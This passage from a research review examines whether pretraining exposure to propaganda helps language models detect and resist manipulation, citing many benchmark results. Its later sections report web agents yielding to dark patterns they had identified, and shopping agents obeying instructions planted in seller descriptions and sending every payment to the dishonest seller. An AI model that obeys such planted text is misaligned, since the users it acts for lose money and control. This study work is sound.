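| Offensive language | Hate speech | 0.545 | 0.547 |
| Abuse | Offensive language | 0.710 | 0.713 |
| Abuse | Abuse | 0.727 | 0.765 |
| Abuse | Hate speech | 0.611 | 0.624 |
| Hate speech | Offensive language | 0.572 | 0.543 |
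| Hate speech | Abuse | 0.590 | 0.555 |
| Hate speech | Hate speech | 0.480 | 0.516 |

HateBERT gained 0.6 points on offensive language, 3.8 on abuse and 3.6 on hate speech when the fine-tuning and the test used the same labels. The scores varied by about 0.6 to 0.8 points between runs, so the gain on offensive language could be noise.

HateBERT's gain on abuse is the most convincing because it was much larger than its gain on offensive language, which was tested on the same tweets. Learning how people write on social media, which BERT had seen little of, should have helped about equally with both. The difference suggests that HateBERT also learned something about attacks on people, though this is not conclusive because the abuse test left more room for improvement. After fine-tuning on offensive language, HateBERT also beat BERT on the abuse test in both precision (0.55 against 0.51) and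 recall (0.70 against 0.69), so it wasn't just flagging more tweets.

The gain on hate speech is harder to interpret because BERT did better on the hate speech test after fine-tuning on the abuse tweets (0.611) than after fine-tuning on hate speech itself (0.480). The hate speech training and test tweets probably differ a good deal.

HateBERT's advantage over BERT reversed when the models were trained on the hate speech tweets and tested on offensive language or abuse. HateBERT caught 18% of the offensive tweets, compared with 22% for BERT, and a smaller share of its flags were correct (47% against 54%). Caselli and colleagues attribute the pattern to the labels, because hate speech is a narrow category and a model trained on it doesn't easily generalize to a broader one. That explains why both models did badly but not why HateBERT did worse. Perhaps its extra pretraining let it learn the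 narrow category more closely.

The size of the gain also depends on the details of the training. The first draft of Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2020) used a larger collection of 71 million tokens from banned communities. The gains were smaller (0.2, 1.8 and 1.4 points), and HateBERT beat BERT in only three of the six cross-dataset tests, compared with four in the final version. The training settings may have changed along with the corpus, so this doesn't show that a smaller amount of abusive text works better. It does show that such choices can shift the results by a couple of points in either direction.

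### Left, right and the other side's falsehoods

Propaganda usually takes a side, so a model that reads a lot of it might absorb its claims as well as learn what it looks like. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, trained RoBERTa further on six collections of text, with left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning sets from both news and Reddit. (The centrist Reddit posts came from communities that aren't about politics.) Each Reddit collection had between about 800,000 and 950,000 posts, or roughly 33 to 47 million tokens. That is close to the size of HateBERT's corpus, but the researchers first used a classifier to remove posts that might be hateful, which left ordinary partisan writing.

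The extra training shifted the model's political leaning. Feng and colleagues measured this with the Political Compass, an online questionnaire of 62 statements that places people on a social and an economic scale, each from −10 to 10. Training on left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal). Most of the other shifts were small.

They then fine-tuned the original RoBERTa and the four partisan versions to detect hate speech, using two large datasets, and misinformation, using 29,556 items from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The main scores are balanced accuracy, which averages the share of bad items the model catches and the share of good items it lets through. The last two columns average the scores for individual news outlets, one for five outlets on the left, such as CNN and the *New York Times*, and the other for five on the right,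 such as Fox and Breitbart.

| Extra training text | Hate speech, set A | Hate speech, set B | Misinformation | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.74 | 90.26 | 88.80 | not reported | not reported |
| Left-leaning news | 88.75 | 90.19 | 88.61 | 87.0 | 91.2 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 88.78 | 89.95 | 87.84 | 86.8 | 90.8 |
| Right-leaning news | 88.45 | 89.30 | 86.51 | 88.6 | 87.7 |
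| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.34 | 89.87 | 86.01 | 87.4 | 91.0 |

Training on partisan text did not improve detection overall. On hate speech, the four partisan-trained versions scored within a point of the original model. On misinformation, all four scored lower, and three of the losses were statistically significant. The largest was 2.8 points, for the version trained on right-leaning Reddit.

Feng and colleagues mainly found that each side's models were stricter with the other side's outlets. On left-leaning outlets, the right-leaning models scored about a point higher on average than the left-leaning ones. On right-leaning outlets, the left-leaning models averaged nearly two points higher, but only because the model trained on right-leaning news scored lower. The model trained on right-leaning Reddit did as well as the left-leaning models.

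The differences also depend on a small number of articles. The scores for *National Review* are all either 92.59% or 96.30%, which match 25 and 26 correct answers out of 27. If there were only 27 items, each article changes the score by nearly four points. The pattern is plausible, but these data support it only weakly.

It is also unclear whether training on partisan text made a model better at catching the other side's falsehoods or worse at catching its own side's, because Feng and colleagues didn't break down the original RoBERTa's results by outlet. Two of their examples point to the second explanation. The original model correctly rejected both a claim by Donald Trump about record crime and one by Bernie Sanders about water prices in Flint, Michigan. The right-leaning models accepted Trump's claim, and the left-leaning ones accepted Sanders's. The partisan models' lower overall scores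 also fit this explanation.

Feng and colleagues report that left-leaning models did better at detecting hate speech against minorities, and that right-leaning models tended to do better on hate speech against men and white people. One of the printed examples shows right-leaning models overlooking racism, but the model trained on right-leaning Reddit caught 87% of the hateful posts about Black people, the same as the model trained on left-leaning Reddit. It also raised more false alarms, with 76% of its flags correct, against 81% for the left-leaning model. On posts about Muslims and LGBTQ+ people, its precision was three or four points lower and its recall was about the same or higher. A model with the same hit rate and more false alarms has a lower d', so right-leaning Reddit posts seem to have left the model less able to tell hateful posts about these groups from harmless ones, much as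 toxicity filtering did to the models that Welbl and colleagues tested.

One of Feng and colleagues' two practical suggestions is to combine the partisan models, whose joint predictions scored 1.5 to 2.1 points higher than the original RoBERTa on the three tests. They credit the variety of viewpoints, but combining models often helps even when the models share a viewpoint. Paraschiv and colleagues gained 1.4 points by taking a vote among five snapshots of one model trained on fake and partisan news. Feng and colleagues did not compare their partisan group with a group of ordinary RoBERTa models, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the variety of viewpoints.

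The other suggestion is to choose the extra text to suit the task, for example by training a model further on text from communities that criticize white supremacy so that it can detect white supremacist hate speech. HateBERT took the opposite approach and trained on text written by abusers. Both could work, because the tasks differ. Abuse is largely visible in the wording, so training on more of it helps, whereas judging a political claim depends partly on what a model treats as true, which a one-sided corpus can distort. Both considerations apply to propaganda. Training on a lot of one government's propaganda could make a model more familiar with the techniques but also more likely to accept the claims. No one seems to have tested whether the two effects occur together.

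### Why adding text doesn't show what removing it would do

None of the three detection studies compared its extra text with neutral text of the same kind. BERT could have improved at finding propaganda because it was trained on millions of news articles, whatever their slant. Feng and colleagues had suitable neutral text in their centrist collections, but they tested detection only with the left-leaning and right-leaning versions of their model.

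The measured benefit of extra training can depend heavily on what it is compared with. *A Domain-adaptive Pre-training Approach for Language Bias Detection in News* (2022) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers trained RoBERTa further on text from various fields and then fine-tuned it to recognize hyperpartisan news. It scored an F1 of 0.88 after extra training on general news and 0.76 after extra training on an unrelated field. Extra training on propaganda would look very helpful if it were compared with the same amount of training on biomedical papers.

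A bigger limit is that the models had been trained on a great deal of text before the experiments began. BERT's original training text was books and Wikipedia, and RoBERTa's also included news and other web pages. The two studies that used BERT found gains in detection, and the one that used RoBERTa found almost none. This fits the idea that a model learns most from its first exposure to a kind of writing, and it is the best hint in these experiments that a model trained without manipulative text would be worse at detecting it. But the studies also used different text and different tests, and Feng and colleagues had removed the hateful posts.

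Models trained on recent web crawls had much more of this material in their training data than BERT did. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a study of state media in web data, state media supply a substantial share of the text in several languages with little online content, up to 17.8% for Uyghur. These outlets also carry ordinary news, so the figures overstate the share of propaganda. Solomon Messing, a co-author of the Nature study by Waight and colleagues, has since found that newer models complete phrases from state-coordinated media at substantially higher rates than the models in that study.

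Adding propaganda to a model's training data can help only a little when the model has already seen many examples, even if removing all of them would do much more harm. The HateBERT results, by contrast, might overstate the effect of removing abusive text from a web crawl. HateBERT was trained on its 43 million tokens of abuse 100 times, after all its other training, which is much heavier exposure than seeing the same posts once, scattered through the crawl.

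## How well models trained on the open web detect manipulation

Researchers have mostly tested today's large language models on propaganda detection zero-shot, meaning with instructions but no worked examples. The models usually beat guessing, though seldom by much, and small models trained on labeled examples do as well or better. Developers trained the large models on web text that contained plenty of propaganda, so these results are rough evidence that reading propaganda isn't enough to make a model good at recognizing it.

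Post-training may also have taught the models something about manipulation, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining data. The best-known benchmark has also been public since 2019, so its articles and labels may have been in the models' training data.

### The tasks and the scores

Most benchmarks use news text in which annotators marked persuasion techniques. The 2019 corpus has 18 techniques, which the organizers of the 2020 competition merged into 14, and later benchmarks use 23 or 25. Depending on the benchmark, a model has to decide whether a sentence contains any technique, name the techniques in it, or mark the exact words that use a technique and name it.

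Nearly all of these tests report F1, which combines precision P and recall R as follows:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If annotators marked ten passages in an article and a model flags eight, four of them correctly, its precision is 0.5, its recall is 0.4 and its F1 is 0.44.

*A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for fact-checkers that includes a classifier fine-tuned on 23 techniques, such as loaded language and the straw man. The classifier was tested on nine languages, three of them absent from its training. Its micro F1, which pools all decisions and so mostly reflects common techniques, was 0.42. Its macro F1, which gives each technique equal weight, was 0.24. The gap implies that the classifier does badly on many of the rarer techniques.

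### Prompted models against trained classifiers

*ProBel* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest models covered here on English and Arabic news and social media posts. It counted a text as propaganda if annotators had marked at least one propaganda technique in it. The scores below are the average of the F1 for propaganda and the F1 for all other texts.

| Model | English | Arabic |
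|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.470 | 0.499 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 0.437 | 0.672 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 0.683 | 0.439 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, prompted | 0.671 | 0.442 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 0.657 | 0.646 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | 0.673 | 0.505 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 0.735 | 0.763 |

The fine-tuned model, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on more than 37,000 labeled texts, beat every prompted model in both languages. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are far more capable in general, but in English they did no better than the same small model before fine-tuning. If too little pretraining text were holding models back, the largest ones should have done better.

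The prompted models probably lack information about the annotators' threshold for propaganda. Under this study's rule, one loaded phrase can make a sentence propaganda, which is not how most people use the word. The prompts included definitions, but a definition of loaded language can't specify how loaded a word has to be to count.

Kmainasi and colleagues trained a model only to judge whether a text was propaganda, then enlarged its English training set from about 4,500 texts to about 18,800. Its score rose from 0.582 to 0.711 on their new test set but fell from 0.641 to 0.593 on an older one. The extra labeled texts seem to have taught the model patterns specific to one dataset as well as something about propaganda. Training on several tasks in two languages raised both scores.

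Models do much worse when they have to find and name the techniques. GPT-4 scored about 0.11 in both English and Arabic at marking passages with the right technique, while fine-tuned models scored 0.255 in English and 0.421 in Arabic (the English scores come from different test sets). Piskorski and colleagues prompted five models from 2024 and 2025 to say which of six broad persuasion strategies appeared in Bulgarian, Polish and Russian sentences, and micro F1 ranged from 0.25 to 0.40. Classifying whole sentences is easier than classifying phrases. F1 rose from 0.30 to 0.82 when Jose and colleagues switched from phrases to sentences and trained a separate classifier for each of the six most common techniques they had chosen.

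Prompted models seem to do best on whole articles. *Unmasking Propaganda* (Creanga, Lihor and Dinu, 2026) gave models complete articles from the 2020 competition and asked which of the 14 techniques appeared in them. The best prompted model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 0.636, about the same as a fine-tuned classifier (0.632). Newer models generally did better than older ones, and Llama 3 scored only 0.274.

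Creanga and colleagues' claim that this is a new record on the 2020 task rests on an unfair comparison. Entrants in 2020 had to name the technique used in each marked passage, whereas this model only had to list the techniques used in the article as a whole. Creanga and colleagues also call 0.636 a macro score, but it is the result of applying the formula above to the model's overall precision (0.54) and recall (0.78). The model's 14 scores for individual techniques average about 0.52.

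Those 14 scores run from 0.94 for loaded language and 0.82 for name calling down to 0.24 for clichés that cut off thought and 0.18 for bandwagon appeals ("everyone is doing it"). Even the 0.94 may not mean much, because a long article from a partisan outlet will very often contain some loaded language, so a model could score well by reporting it in every article.

Programs with no understanding of language can also detect techniques that depend on word choice. Piskorski and colleagues trained a simple classifier on sequences of three to five characters and gave it passages already known to contain a technique. In Polish, it scored 0.68 on loaded language and 0 on the straw man. The prompted language models showed a similar pattern on a yes-or-no test for each broad strategy, scoring between 0.33 and 0.50 on manipulative wording but between 0.08 and 0.28 on distraction, the group that includes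 the straw man and whataboutism.

### Overt and subtle persuasion

In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) tested whether persuasion is harder to spot when a language model writes or rewrites it. They took human-written persuasive texts from news articles, diplomats' posts on X and a Reddit debating forum. Four models then paraphrased each text, rewrote it to be subtler or more forceful, or wrote a new persuasive text from a one-sentence summary of it. The same models also served as zero-shot detectors, deciding whether each text was persuasive.

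In English, paraphrasing lowered the detectors' F1 by an average of 0.7% compared with the human-written texts, while subtle rewriting lowered it by 20.4%. Forceful rewriting raised it by 5.3% and free writing by 9.8%. The scores for the news texts were:

| Detector | Human-written | Subtle rewrite | Forceful rewrite | Free writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.740 | 0.403 | 0.815 | 0.896 |
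| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.746 | 0.458 | 0.811 | 0.874 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.757 | 0.645 | 0.821 | 0.856 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.755 | 0.652 | 0.795 | 0.812 |

Half of the texts in each test were persuasive, so a detector that flagged everything would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667. The scores on human-written news are not far above that. On the Reddit texts, Gemini 2.0 Flash had an F1 between 0.629 and 0.677 in every condition, about what it would get by flagging nearly everything.

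F1 also hides how many subtle texts the detectors missed. With equal numbers of persuasive and other texts, F1 depends on the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate FA:

F1 = 2H / (1 + H + FA), so H = F1 × (1 + FA) / (2 − F1)

If each condition used the same non-persuasive texts, the false-alarm rate did not change, and the hit rates can be compared without knowing it. GPT-4.1 Mini caught about 43% as many subtle rewrites as originals (0.252 / 0.587), while Gemini 2.0 Flash caught about 80% as many. Since the hit rate on the free writing can't exceed 100%, GPT-4.1 Mini's false-alarm rate was at most about 23%. If it was 20%, the hit rate fell from about 70% on originals to 30% on subtle rewrites, and d' fell from about 1.4 to 0.3. Gemini's smaller loss may come mostly from flagging texts more readily, since its lower score on the free writing suggests more false alarms.

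A lack of persuasion in the subtle rewrites is unlikely to explain a drop in detection as large as GPT-4.1 Mini's. Modzelewski and colleagues had pairs of trained annotators check 400 of the generated English texts, and 97.7% met the criteria for being persuasive and following the instructions. That figure is for the generated texts as a whole, so the subtle ones may have done worse.

The wording of the texts is a better explanation. The subtle rewrites used "might" more often than the originals and relied more on plain statements, while the forceful ones used more comparatives and superlatives such as "faster" and "worst". The detectors seem to have depended on such overt signs. Subtle rewriting also lowered F1 in German, French, Italian, Polish and Russian, by 9% to 43%. All four detectors are small or mid-sized models from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones may lose less.

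### Definitions, examples and reasoning

If prompted models don't know how annotators apply the labels, better prompts might help. The simplest attempt is to ask for an explanation of each answer, but this improved only five of the 16 models that Creanga and colleagues tested, and only one of those by more than a point. The rest got worse. GPT-4.1's recall rose from 0.71 to 0.95, but its precision fell from 0.54 to 0.37. Having to justify its answers apparently made it list more techniques without choosing them better.

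In *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation*, Afroz, Vardhan and Akhtar (2026) had a model reason about each training article and mark the passages that used a propaganda technique. The model repeated this over 25 rounds, each time with reasoning from other articles in its prompt. A new attempt replaced the saved one only if its marked passages matched the human annotations better. At test time, the prompt included a few of the saved examples.

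The tests used Indian political news, with 20 techniques, and the 2020 competition corpus. The table shows scores for Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, on a version of F1 that gives partial credit for overlapping passages.

| Method | Indian news | 2020 corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 0.263 | 0.187 |
| One worked example | 0.318 | 0.200 |
| Two worked examples | 0.154 | 0.195 |
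| Instructions to reason step by step | 0.285 | 0.186 |
| Refined reasoning | 0.364 | 0.155 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.412 | 0.235 |

On Indian news, the refined reasoning closed about two-thirds of the gap between instructions and fine-tuning. On the 2020 corpus it did worse than the instructions alone, and the best reported variant, which used a different model, reached only 0.200. Afroz and colleagues think the topics explain the difference. The Indian articles cover two related events, protests over a citizenship law and protests by farmers, so the examples in the prompt resemble the article being tested. The 2020 articles cover many unrelated topics.

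Their own transfer test casts some doubt on this. Reasoning refined on the Indian articles did better on the 2020 corpus (0.185 to 0.224) than reasoning refined on the 2020 corpus itself, although protests in India are even further from its topics. The result also depends on the measure. Under the 2020 competition's scoring method, the refined reasoning beat fine-tuning on Indian news, 0.277 to 0.210.

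Detection did not improve as much as the explanations did. Expert raters judged 83% of the refined explanations good at sticking to the intended technique, compared with none of the original ones, but the same people had annotated the data. The model still missed sarcasm, such as a remark dismissing a promise of citizenship as a lollipop, and it wrongly flagged "unlawful" in a passage the annotators had left unmarked.

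Human labels also contributed to the gain on Indian news, because the program used them to choose which reasoning to keep. Kmainasi and colleagues tested a related idea by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on explanations that GPT-5 had written with access to the correct answers. This raised the model's score on the yes-or-no task, averaged over the two languages, from 0.561 to 0.697. Training directly on the annotations raised it to 0.749.

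### How much annotators disagree

Annotators sometimes mark different passages, and no model can match them all, so some of the gap between these scores and 1 is unavoidable. In Afroz and colleagues' corpus, pairs of annotators matched each other at 0.63 on an F1 for overlapping passages. The fine-tuned model's 0.412 looks better compared with 0.63 than with 1. But 0.63 is only a rough estimate of the best achievable score, since it comes from 20 articles with 46 marked passages, which the researchers selected to include ambiguous cases.

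Raw agreement can overstate reliability. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of AI agents influencing one another, annotators judged whether an automated scorer had labeled persuasion correctly. Pairs of annotators agreed 75% of the time, but their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.19. Since kappa is (observed − chance) / (1 − chance), this implies they would have agreed about 69% of the time by chance. The annotators accepted 76% of the scorer's labels, about as often as they agreed with each other, which is weak evidence that either the scorer or the annotators were reliable.

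Agreement is much higher on broader questions. Three experts working with Jose and colleagues agreed with a kappa of 0.86 on whether whole news articles were propaganda. Common techniques are also easier to agree on than rare ones. In *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), two experts labeling chatbot replies had a kappa of 0.847 when all the decisions were pooled and 0.597 when each technique counted equally. *MAFALDA* (2023), a benchmark of logical fallacies, treats some disagreement as legitimate and accepts several labels for the same passage. This scoring would penalize a model less for defensible readings.

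Disagreement among human labelers doesn't explain all of the models' errors. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026) used a language model to label conversations in which one person asks another to donate to charity. The model's agreement with the human labels was 0.507 (kappa), while the human labelers had agreed with each other at above 0.70 on a similar measure. Part of that gap may come from translating between two lists of strategies. *ProBel* provides stronger evidence, because its fine-tuned model outperformed GPT-5 on the same test labels, however noisy they were. The labels therefore contained a pattern that GPT-5 had not learned from its training or from the definitions in its prompt.

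### What exposure contributed

These results count against the idea that a model becomes a reliable detector of manipulation just by training on the web. A plausible reason is that propaganda on the web is rarely labeled, so a model can learn to predict the next word of a leaflet without learning to classify the leaflet as propaganda. The mixed results of extra pretraining on fake and partisan news also fit this explanation.

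But exposure to manipulative text can help a model detect manipulation even if it isn't enough for the model to do it well. GPT-5 scored 0.657 on English sentences, and a version trained without propaganda might have scored 0.65 or 0.50. Comparing existing models can't show how much exposure matters, because they also differ in size, other training text and post-training.

The scores limit how much filtering could lower performance on these particular tests. Random guessing scored 0.470 on the English sentences, so a filter that destroyed GPT-5's ability to detect propaganda would lower its score by about 0.19. GPT-4 scored about 0.11 at marking and naming techniques, so filtering could lower that score very little. Scores could fall further on overt persuasion, where the detectors in Modzelewski and colleagues' study often scored above 0.8. A filter would also find and remove overt propaganda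 most easily. But a model trained without it would still have read angry reviews, sports columns and election speeches, which use many of the same superlatives and loaded words, and it might learn the overt signs from those instead.

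## Whether a model that detects manipulation also resists it

People who worry about filtering assume that recognizing manipulation protects a model from it. Researchers have tested models against lying sellers, deceptive websites, slanted claims and persistent arguers. The results suggest that recognition helps, but that models often give in for other reasons.

Suppose a model comparing suppliers reads that every sensible firm has already signed with one of them. It may not recognize this as pressure, or it may recognize it but go along because its user keeps pushing for that supplier. It may have no way to check how many firms have signed. The page may also contain a line telling AI assistants to pick this supplier, and the model may obey it. Removing manipulative text from pretraining data would plausibly make a model worse at recognizing the pressure. It is much less clear why it would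 make a model more deferential to its user, more obedient to web pages or less able to get evidence.

### Agents that spot a trick and fall for it

No published study seems to have set out to measure how detection and resistance correlate in the same models. The closest is *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025), which tested how web agents, language models that operate a browser for a user, respond to dark patterns. These are website designs that steer people into choices they didn't intend, such as a pre-ticked box for premium delivery.

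The study used 700 tasks, 600 on websites generated for it and 100 on saved copies of real websites. A typical task was to buy a bouquet for under $30. Every dark pattern was avoidable, and an agent counted as yielding if the pattern worked on it, whether or not it finished the task. Each agent tried each task ten times. On versions of the generated websites without dark patterns, the agents finished at least about 99% of tasks and never did what the patterns were meant to make them do.

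The six agents gave in to the dark patterns in 60% to 79% of attempts on the generated sites and 55% to 71% on the real ones. People who did the same tasks without being told about the patterns gave in in 31% and 33% of attempts, respectively.

Cuvin and colleagues also showed four of the models the same screenshots and page text and asked them to identify any dark pattern. The table gives the share of tasks in which each model answered correctly at least once, and the share of steps at which it answered correctly. The last three columns show how often agents running on that model gave in to dark patterns on the generated sites when they had no help, a general warning about dark patterns, or a second model pointing out the suspect element.

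| Model | Spotted, by task | Spotted, by step | Yielded, no help | Yielded, general warning | Yielded, element pointed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69% | 71% | 70.8% | 60.3% | 39.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 61% | 74.0% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 39% | 75.6% | 64.1% | 46.6% |
| GPT-4o | 73% | 32% | 78.5% | 59.6% | 48.3% |

The models could spot the pattern in roughly two-thirds of tasks but yielded in about three-quarters of attempts. GPT-4o spotted the pattern in 73% of tasks and yielded in 78.5% of attempts, so in at least 51.5% of cases it must have yielded to a pattern it could identify when asked. For the other three models, the minimum is about 40%.

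Whether better detectors resist better depends on how detection is measured. Measured by task, GPT-4o was the best detector and the worst resister, and detection and resistance were barely related across the four models. Measured by step, the models that identified patterns more consistently yielded less, in exactly the order that the worry about naive models would predict. I'd be wary of this result, because four models would line up perfectly by chance one time in 24, and there were two measures to choose from. Even at face value the relationship is weak, since GPT-5 identified patterns at more than twice as many steps as GPT-4o but yielded only about 8 points less.

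The detection figures also don't include a false-alarm rate on clean pages, so a model that flags dark patterns too readily would look better than it should. The model must also name the right category, which limits how much this could inflate its score.

### Does being told help?

Comparing models doesn't establish whether noticing a trick *causes* a model to avoid it. The last two columns of the table come closer to testing this, because they show how the same agent behaves when given different information.

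A general warning that defined dark patterns, gave examples and told agents to avoid them lowered the average rate at which they yielded from 75% to 63%. Pointing out the specific element lowered it to 46%. So recognizing manipulation protects an agent to some extent, and recognizing the specific element protects it more.

But it protects less than one might expect. If the second model found the pattern in about 68% of tasks, as the four models did when tested alone, and the agents avoided every pattern it pointed out, yielding should have dropped by about 68%, to around 24%. It dropped by 38%. At that detection rate, the agents still yielded to more than two-fifths of the patterns the second model had just pointed out. This is a rough figure, since the second model may have flagged some patterns too late, or flagged them at one step and missed them at the next.

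The agents' written reasoning shows how this happens. One agent, shopping for a vinyl cutter, called a "HOT DEAL!" pop-up a classic pressured sales tactic and then complied with it. Another was asked whether it would "oppose not allowing" a site to pass on personal information. It correctly described the double negative as deceptive and worked out that the phrase means "allow", but then answered yes, intending to refuse. Cuvin and colleagues report that the most common error among agents with either kind of help was to detect the trick and then reason their way into falling for it, though they don't give counts.

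People aren't so different. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot steered shoppers toward sponsored products, and the shoppers largely stuck with their choices even after the researchers revealed the persuasion. (This isn't necessarily a mistake, as the product may have been perfectly good.)

### Obeying the page

The patterns that worked best on the agents obstructed them, for example by hiding a price comparison behind a pop-up. The four agents in the table yielded to these patterns in 95% to 100% of attempts, compared with 44% for people. Cuvin and colleagues suspect that models trained to follow instructions also follow instructions they find on a page, particularly official-sounding ones. One agent had been told that a terms-and-conditions page was a dark pattern and had noticed the close button, but still concluded that it had to accept the terms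 to buy a router.

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, separate obedience from persuasion more cleanly. They built a simulated market at Microsoft in which some agents shopped for customers and others sold for restaurants or building contractors. The shopping agents had to find a business that offered everything the customer wanted, at the lowest price. Some sellers put manipulation in their business descriptions:

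- Fake credentials, such as an invented Michelin listing.
- Invented popularity, such as a claim to have 50,000 satisfied customers.
- Fear of the competition, such as a warning about food poisoning at nearby restaurants.
- Planted instructions, which are lines dressed up as system messages that order shopping agents to choose this seller. A stronger version announced an emergency and said that the rival restaurants had been closed or were under investigation.

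Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by the manipulation. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also mostly resisted it, though the stronger planted instructions had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much easier to exploit. Planted instructions often led these three models to send all their payments to the dishonest seller, while ordinary sales tactics increased its income by less. Fake credentials and false claims of popularity worked particularly well on the two small models.

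A model that obeys a planted instruction has failed to keep track of who is entitled to give it orders. Changing how much propaganda it reads would not obviously affect that ability. The same goes for an agent that clicks "accept" because it read on a page that it must. The emergency message is a mixed case because it works through fear as well as false authority. Bansal and colleagues don't report whether the agents ever identified a tactic in their reasoning, so we can't tell from their results how often a model recognized a lie and paid the liar anyway.

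### Not having the fact

Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly ignored invented claims of popularity in the simulated market, but on the *DECEPTICON* websites it yielded to similar claims, such as dubious reviews and counts of other shoppers, in 87.5% of attempts. The two studies count yielding differently, but I think the results differ mostly because the agent in the market could check more. The customer's request specified the dishes and the amenities, and the agent could ask each restaurant about them and compare prices. A task like "purchase the best air fryer" gives an agent very little to go on except the page's claims, and the agent would still have to choose an air fryer even if it knew that reviews are often fake.

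Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, measured how much it matters whether a model has the relevant facts. They asked a language model to rewrite true and false claims using 23 persuasion techniques, one at a time, while keeping the facts the same. A human annotator checked samples, and the researchers dropped the eight techniques that too often changed a claim or made it impossible to check. They then gave the rewritten claims to models fine-tuned to label claims true or false. The models saw either the claim alone or the claim with the relevant passages or tables from Wikipedia.

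The table shows how often rewriting changed RoBERTa's verdict from a correct "false" to an incorrect "true". FEVER has short claims, and FEVEROUS has longer ones with more evidence for each.

| Technique | FEVER, claim only | FEVER, with evidence | FEVEROUS, claim only | FEVEROUS, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague wording | 73% | 38% | 65% | 15% |
| Slogan | 74% | 7% | 66% | 18% |
| Flag waving | 51% | 10% | 59% | 6% |
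| Appeal to popularity | 30% | 5% | 45% | 6% |
| Loaded language | 27% | 4% | 31% | 3% |
| Whataboutism | 21% | 2% | 21% | 2% |
| Name calling | 12% | 2% | 11% | 3% |
| All 15 techniques | 31% | 7% | 32% | 4% |

When the model had the evidence, emotional language rarely fooled it. Loaded language and name calling, the most common techniques in the 2019 propaganda corpus, worked 2% to 4% of the time. Vague wording, which is not much like emotional rhetoric, still worked. For example, replacing "50 days" with "approximately one and a half months" makes it harder to see that the evidence contradicts the claim.

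But evidence did not make the model robust in general. After rewriting, the model was more likely to reject true claims when it had evidence (39% on FEVER) than when it didn't (22%), and its overall accuracy with evidence on FEVER fell from 94% to 76%. Its AUC also fell, from 97.9 to 86.2, so it had become worse at telling true claims from false ones, not just more suspicious of persuasive wording. Some of this decline is excusable, since about 8% of the rewritten claims in the human check had become too vague or subjective to verify.

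These averages are for an attacker who picks a technique at random. An attacker who tried all 15 on each claim and kept the most damaging one cut accuracy with evidence on FEVER to 16%. Vague rewrites also made it harder to find the right Wikipedia page. They cut the share of the evidence that a search program found in its top five results by 54 percentage points with keyword search and 44 points with a search method that compares meanings.

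Leite and colleagues point out that the language models they tested had probably been pretrained on persuasive text, since such models write it so well. If so, this exposure did not make them resistant to it.

A narrow filter that removes only propaganda would leave most of the relevant facts in the training data. A broad filter might remove many of them too. If it removed the history lesson along with the leaflet about the millers, the model would no longer know that the harvest had failed, and would have less reason to doubt the leaflet's story if someone repeated it. So a broad filter could make a model easier to mislead without affecting its ability to recognize manipulation.

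### Deferring to whoever is talking

A manipulator who keeps arguing through a conversation can get a model to assert that the Earth is flat, even though the model has the facts to reject that claim. Tests of this kind of persuasion usually ask for the model's view before the argument starts, so that ignorance alone can't explain a changed answer.

In *Persuade Me if You Can*, Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025) had pairs of language models hold conversations in which one tried to persuade the other of a contestable opinion or a piece of misinformation. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B were about equally good persuaders, but GPT-4o was over 50% more resistant to misinformation. OpenAI's o4-mini was both a strong persuader and hard to persuade. Two models can therefore be equally persuasive but differ a lot in how easily they are persuaded, which makes it hard to infer a model's resistance from its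 skill at persuasion. In their conference summary, they call susceptibility a distinct property that existing safety tests miss.

Whether a question has a clear answer also matters here. In *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024), persuasion changed the decisions of two small models of that time, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, in almost half of the morally ambiguous scenarios, but it largely failed when the scenarios had a clear answer. The ambiguous cases are weak evidence about resistance, because they have no well-founded answer to defend, and changing one's mind about a real dilemma after hearing an argument isn't obviously a failure.

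A model can also defer because the user asked it to. *Confirming Our Biases* (2026) found that when a prompt was explicitly framed to support or challenge a position, every model tested followed the framing at rates well above the 50% baseline. The study calls this manipulation, but a model that argues for a position because the user wants the case for it may be following a reasonable request, and recognizing the framing would not be a reason to refuse.

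Whether a model resists manipulation it detects probably depends more on post-training than on pretraining data, since post-training is where developers teach models to go along with users. *Vulnerability of LLMs’ Stated Belief* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) tested six models on facts, medical questions and social bias over several turns. Such tests measure only what a model says it believes. A model that says "you're right" might have been convinced or might only be agreeing. These two cases would call for different remedies, but they can't be distinguished from the answer alone.

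### Whether larger models resist better

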